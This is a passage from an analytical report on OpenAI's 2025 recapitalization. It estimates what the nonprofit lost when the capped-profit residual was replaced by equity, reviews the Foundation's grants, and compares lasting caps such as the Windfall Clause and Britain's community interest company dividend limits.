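In return, the Foundation received shares worth $130 billion and a warrant worth perhaps $27 billion, about $157 billion in total. That is less than the old claim was worth in three of the four cases. At 60 percent volatility with fixed caps, the loss is about $248 billion, close to Mowshowitz's lower estimate. The nonprofit gains from the exchange only if OpenAI's future is fairly predictable and the escalator applied to every holder. OpenAI's future was hard to predict, but it is unclear how many holders had the escalator, and that could change the loss by well over $100 billion.

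The critics' case would be weaker if the Foundation ran out of good uses for money, but a charity can always give money directly to people. The $3.43 trillion loss in the last row of the first table amounts to more than $400 for every person on Earth. Even if the Foundation could use only $500 billion well, its 26 percent would not provide that much until total payouts reached $1.92 trillion. In more profitable futures, it would have lost nothing it could use. The critics' case would then depend on moderately large successes, with total payouts between $363 billion and $1.92 trillion, and Korinek's figures would not strengthen it.

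Another of the critics' claims is less convincing. According to Lovely, Mowshowitz thinks that control of the company alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20 and 40 percent of the shares. A controlling owner can charge for giving up control, but the Foundation still appoints and removes the company's directors, so it gave up only part of the control those shares would pay for.

Mowshowitz also suspects that Microsoft received extra shares at the nonprofit's expense. If Microsoft's earlier 32.5 percent stake left out the nonprofit's share, as he assumes, Microsoft should have ended up with 24 percent of the new company instead of 27 percent, a difference worth about $15 billion. But dilution from recent funding rounds could explain the drop to 27 percent without any transfer from the nonprofit.

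### The case for the exchange

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) says that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is the best argument for the deal. If AGI is dangerous, money for safety research is most useful before it arrives, and the nonprofit would probably have received the residual only afterwards. Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* cites a report that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, so it was far from paying its capped holders. Altman said that the nonprofit could now spend capital relatively quickly, unlike before.

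To get cash from its shares, though, the Foundation has to sell some or borrow against them, and selling reduces its share of any later success. OpenAI could have given the nonprofit money early without abolishing the residual, for example by letting it sell a small part of its claim. The need for early money is therefore a good reason for some exchange, but it doesn't justify these particular terms.

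The new stake also protects the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a successful company without transforming the economy. With total payouts of $275 billion, the Foundation would receive $71.5 billion instead of $6.1 billion. To anyone who thinks AGI is far away or competition will keep profits low, this protection could be worth more than a residual that might never exist.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post makes a bolder argument, that if OpenAI had not become a normal company, all of it would have been worth less than the Foundation's 26 percent stake. If OpenAI would have paid out $500 billion under the old structure, it has to pay out $889 billion under the new one for the Foundation to do equally well. If it would have paid out $1 trillion, it has to pay out $2.8 trillion. The argument works if OpenAI would otherwise have stagnated for lack of capital, but is much harder to defend if the company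 would have done well anyway.

The old claim was also vulnerable, because the 2023 escalator had already reduced the residual and future negotiations might have reduced it further. A secure 26 percent can be better than a larger claim that shrinks whenever OpenAI needs money. But OpenAI itself had agreed to the escalator, and its past concessions are a poor reason to make the nonprofit accept less.

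The attorneys general's decision not to object is some evidence that the terms were fair, since Delaware had its own investment bank analyse the deal. OpenAI says the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But the conditions Delaware and California published contain no valuation of the residual, so outsiders can't check whether 26 percent was a fair price. The officials also had reasons to accept less money in return for stronger safety powers. Mowshowitz, who condemns the financial terms, thinks those powers would matter more than the lost profits if they lasted and the Foundation used them well.

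### What the Foundation owns and spends

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). They consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, probably the warrant.

The stake has since become more valuable, although new shares have diluted it. If the early 2026 round reduced every holder's percentage by a seventh, the Foundation had about 22 percent of a company valued at $852 billion, a stake worth about $190 billion. In October 2026, La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) put the Foundation's share at about a quarter, citing the company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, a 22 percent stake would be worth about $275 billion.

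After OpenAI created the for-profit company, the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI reported $7.6 million in grants, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

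In October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI, but set no deadline. In March 2026, it promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Actual grants have been much smaller than these commitments:

- In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations.
- In May 2026 it set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy.
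- In June it added $9.5 million through its People-First AI Fund for community groups, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).
- In October it announced another $50 million from the same fund for 163 nonprofits.

The Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars by then, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. So the promised early money has begun to arrive, and the Foundation is giving away far more than the old nonprofit did.

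The sums are still small for an organization of its size. The 2025 grants came to about 25 cents for every $1,000 of year-end assets, and $1 billion would be about $6. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on $167 billion. The legal scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the rule doesn't apply here because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

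Critics also question who will benefit from the spending. Lovely predicted that the nonprofit would largely use its money to buy OpenAI's services for other nonprofits and for governments, and Mowshowitz thought the first $50 million fund looked much like that. The 2026 fund's rules are some evidence against this, since its grants are unrestricted and recipients may choose any AI tool or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). But that fund is a small part of the Foundation's plans, and La Nación reported that as of October 2026 the Foundation had not published detailed plans for the rest of its fortune.

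## Why did the cap not hold, and what would a lasting one need?

The cap did not hold because OpenAI needed money from the people who would gain from removing it, while the public, which stood to lose, had no say. Any promise to give up extreme profits has a similar problem, because it is easy to make while the profits are remote, and escaping it becomes more valuable as they get closer.

### Why a promise about remote profits is hard to keep

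In the earlier example where OpenAI eventually pays out $5 trillion, replacing the 2023 caps with ordinary shares moves $3.43 trillion from the nonprofit to investors and employees. A one in 1,000 chance of that outcome adds about $3.4 billion to the expected value of the change for them, and if the chance rises to one in ten, it adds $343 billion.

The nonprofit's expected loss grows just as fast, so in principle it had as much reason to resist as the holders had to push. But its own company was spending billions more than it earned, and if the nonprofit refused its consent, investors could refuse to join the next funding round and leave the company short of money. The nonprofit's directors would also lose nothing personally if the residual shrank.

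OpenAI's history fits this explanation, although two loosenings are a small sample. The caps became stricter while OpenAI needed relatively little money. The cap multiple fell from 20x to 6x between 2019 and 2021, when the company raised $1 billion and then $2 billion from Microsoft. The caps loosened once OpenAI needed much more. The escalator came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, and the recapitalization followed a $40 billion round that depended partly on a restructuring.

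### Where OpenAI's cap was open to change

OpenAI negotiated each cap privately, so it could give one investor better terms without telling the public. The escalator clause reduced the nonprofit's possible residual in 2023, but the memo describing the clause became public only at the 2026 trial.

The nonprofit's board could also agree to change the rules. The 2019 conflict-of-interest rule kept directors from voting themselves money, but it gave them no particular reason to defend the nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap.

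Profits above the cap were meant to benefit humanity, but the public had no vote in OpenAI and no contract with it. Musk's lawsuit failed because he sued too late. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court but chose not to.

California's agreement still allows changes. The nonprofit must report some changes to the California Attorney General in advance, but the list does not include the size of its financial stake or its warrant. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors, and OpenAI and the attorney general can end the agreement if both consent in writing.

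### The case for letting the board change it

A board may have good reason to revise a financing tool like the cap when circumstances change. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI called the cap "an important first step" and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. By 2025 it was selling products around the world, had several strong competitors and needed far more money than it had expected. If the directors had refused to change the cap, they might have preserved the nonprofit's claim on a company that had fallen behind.

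This is a good argument for allowing amendments, but it doesn't show that this amendment was fair. A board acting for the public would have asked what the residual was worth and whether a smaller change would have been enough. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's board asked these questions, and almost all of its members were also directors of the company that wanted the change.

### The Windfall Clause

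*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies pledge to an outside party to donate a rising share of any enormous profits. They would make this pledge long before they had any prospect of such profits. OpenAI helped fund the report.

The share depends on the company's annual profit as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, as with income tax.

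| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 2 percent of gross world product would owe about a tenth of that profit: 1 percent of its profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of gross world product, and 20 percent of its profit between 1 and 2 percent. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

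The Clause is much less strict than OpenAI's cap. If the world economy produced $110 trillion a year, a company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion. Under the 2023 terms, once OpenAI had paid its capped holders, the nonprofit would have received the whole trillion. The Clause is also designed so that every signatory keeps more when it earns more. A company in the 20 percent bracket keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar, so it still has a strong reason to come first.

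In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) illustrate why a company might sign. They imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of 10 percent, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million. Recalculating from the same assumptions gives about $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

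But the pledge becomes far more expensive as success approaches. If the company had a 50 percent chance of earning such profits, starting in five years, the pledge would cost about $1.7 trillion by the same calculation. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize this problem and want companies to sign early, because a company that expects a windfall is less likely to agree. But a company that signs early will still want to escape the pledge later.

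The Clause therefore depends on enforcement. Each company would sign a contract with a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could sue a company that didn't pay. The contract would cover subsidiaries and count the proceeds of selling a valuable AI system as profit, so a company couldn't avoid paying by moving the system elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders in a Delaware company would normally have only three years from signing to challenge the pledge.

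This would improve on OpenAI's structure, where the nonprofit that was owed the residual also controlled the company that wanted to change the terms. A distributor that didn't also control the company could refuse a bad offer. But two parties can always renegotiate a contract, so the distributor would need leaders who were independent of the company and had a duty to the public.

Several objections remain:

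- A company earning a windfall might be powerful enough to defeat or ignore the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making it pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in litigation. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post, argues that a distributor would lack satisfactory remedies if a developer broke the contract.
- Investors might prefer companies that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a signatory pay in shares and sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim to the windfall. This would help it raise money, but each new layer of preferred shares could leave less for the public, as the escalator did at OpenAI.
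- *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the Clause takes profits from a broad group of shareholders and gives them to the chief executive, who would then have more reason to hurry. Independent distributors largely answer this objection, although O'Keefe and colleagues would allow companies some influence over the spending.

No major AI company had adopted a Windfall Clause by the start of 2025. A 2020 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, resolved to "no".

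The nearest thing since then is a fund Anthropic announced in October 2026. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), Anthropic would give the fund 5 percent of its shares, if shareholders approved, and could add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If that value reached ten times the baseline, the fund could hold 15 percent of the shares with each 50 percent rise measured from the previous step, or 41 percent with each measured from the original baseline.

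Like the Clause, the fund could give the public a larger share as the company succeeds. But additions are at the board's discretion and Anthropic would wholly own the fund, so no independent distributor could demand payment. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund.

### Britain's community interest companies

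Britain has tried a cap that companies cannot change by themselves. A community interest company (CIC) is a legal form for businesses with a social purpose. The law limits what CICs can pay private shareholders, and a public official, the CIC Regulator, oversees these companies. The regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013) explains how the limits changed.

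| Payment | Original limit | Limit from 2010 | Limit from October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend on each share | Bank of England base rate plus 5 points | 20% of the sum paid for the share | None |
| All dividends together | 35% of distributable profits | 35% | 35% |
| Interest linked to the company's performance | Base rate plus 4 points | 10% | 20% |

The regulator raised the limit per share in 2010 after CICs complained that they could not attract outside investment. Civil Society's *Regulator raises CIC dividend cap to 20 per cent* adds that low interest rates had made the old limit uncompetitive. But the higher limit did not lead more founders to choose the form of CIC that issues shares. Fewer than a quarter of CICs took that form, and only about 12 percent were subject to the dividend limit.

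The regulator then decided to remove the limit per share. Founders disliked it because it could keep their dividends very small. If four founders had each paid £1 for a share in a CIC with £1,000 available for dividends, the 20 percent limit would have allowed each of them 20 pence. Without that limit, each could have received £250. The rules were also so complicated that almost every CIC that had declared a dividend had miscalculated it.

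The evidence that the limit deterred investors was weaker than the regulator's conclusion suggests. Only 38 organizations and individuals answered the questions about caps. Of these, 22 found the two dividend limits too cumbersome, and many of them were investors and funders, who stood to gain from looser limits. One fund manager said its funds had never invested in a CIC and were very unlikely to under the existing limits. But 78 percent of CICs had chosen a form that cannot pay dividends, so many founders may not have wanted outside shareholders.

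The limit on total dividends remained in place. Some respondents wanted to raise it to 49 percent, but the regulator refused because that would leave less money for the community. A limit set as a percentage of total profits is also easier for investors to accept than a fixed ceiling, because their dividends can keep growing with the company.

This makes a percentage limit less useful for slowing a race. In the earlier example, where first place is worth $5 trillion and second place $500 billion, capped holders gained nothing by coming first rather than second. If they received 35 percent of all profits, coming first would earn them $1.575 trillion more. OpenAI's recapitalization also replaced fixed ceilings with percentages, but the nonprofit got 26 percent, while a CIC must keep at least 65 percent of its distributable profits for the business or the community.

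CICs also had a better procedure for changing the rules. The regulator could raise a cap with a minister's approval, but abolishing one required a change in the law, which Parliament approved on September 2, 2014, according to the CIC Regulator's *Community interest companies operational report second quarter 2014-15* (2014). Before that, the regulator held a public consultation and published the arguments on both sides. Investors still won looser limits twice, and the regulator had a reason to listen to them because it openly wanted to make CICs more popular. But the procedure preserved a substantial limit and let the public see why the other was abolished.

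### What a lasting cap would need

A lasting cap would have to cover OpenAI's rivals. Otherwise investors can put their money into an uncapped company, and the cap does little to slow the others. Community interest companies (CICs) had the same weakness, because a founder who disliked the limits could set up an ordinary company. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to benefit humanity, but they have not agreed on a limit.

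A joint pledge might be stable once everyone had signed. Bova and colleagues found that firms in their model rarely wanted to leave a windfall clause, even after learning how capable their rivals were. But no group of AI companies has tried such a pledge. Competition law could also block an agreement between competitors, and *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists it as a possible obstacle in Britain. A tax would not need every company's consent, but it would need political support in each country with a leading developer, and most of the money would probably stay in those countries.

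The cap would also need an outside enforcer, such as a regulator or a distributor with its own contractual rights. Either would need access to companies' accounts and enough money to fight a long case. California's agreement offers a small precedent, since it lets the attorney general hire experts to review certain major changes and bill OpenAI's nonprofit for their work. Britain has shown that a regulator can supervise capped companies, but most of them are small. Nobody knows whether a regulator could make a trillion-dollar company hand over most of its profits.

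Anyone who wants to loosen the cap should have to pay for it. An independent valuer could publish an estimate of what the public would lose before any change, and the holders who gained would pay at least that much. The earlier option calculation, at 60 percent volatility, implies that the escalator had cut the value of the nonprofit's claim by $146 billion as of October 2025, if it applied to every holder. If OpenAI's investors had faced a bill even a tenth that size in 2023, they might have settled for an inflation adjustment.

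A price for amending the cap would make it more expensive to raise money and could delay a change the company urgently needed. The valuation would also be open to dispute, because it depends on guesses about how profitable AGI will be. Parliament's role in changing the rules for community interest companies (CICs) made amendment slower and more public, but shareholders did not have to compensate communities for the lost limit. A cap with a real price for amendment has not been tested.

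Finally, the limit would have to apply to the people who decide how fast the company moves. OpenAI's cap barely affected Altman, and employees could sell their units long before reaching their caps. A stricter version would count money from share sales towards each person's limit and cover executives' stakes in companies that do business with the developer. The CIC rules are a modest example. They limit performance-linked interest because investors could otherwise take unlimited profits as interest instead of dividends.

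This would probably be the most harmful condition for a company to adopt alone, because its best researchers could earn far more elsewhere. Even if all companies adopted it, they would still have non-financial reasons to race. No leading AI company has tried a limit this broad.
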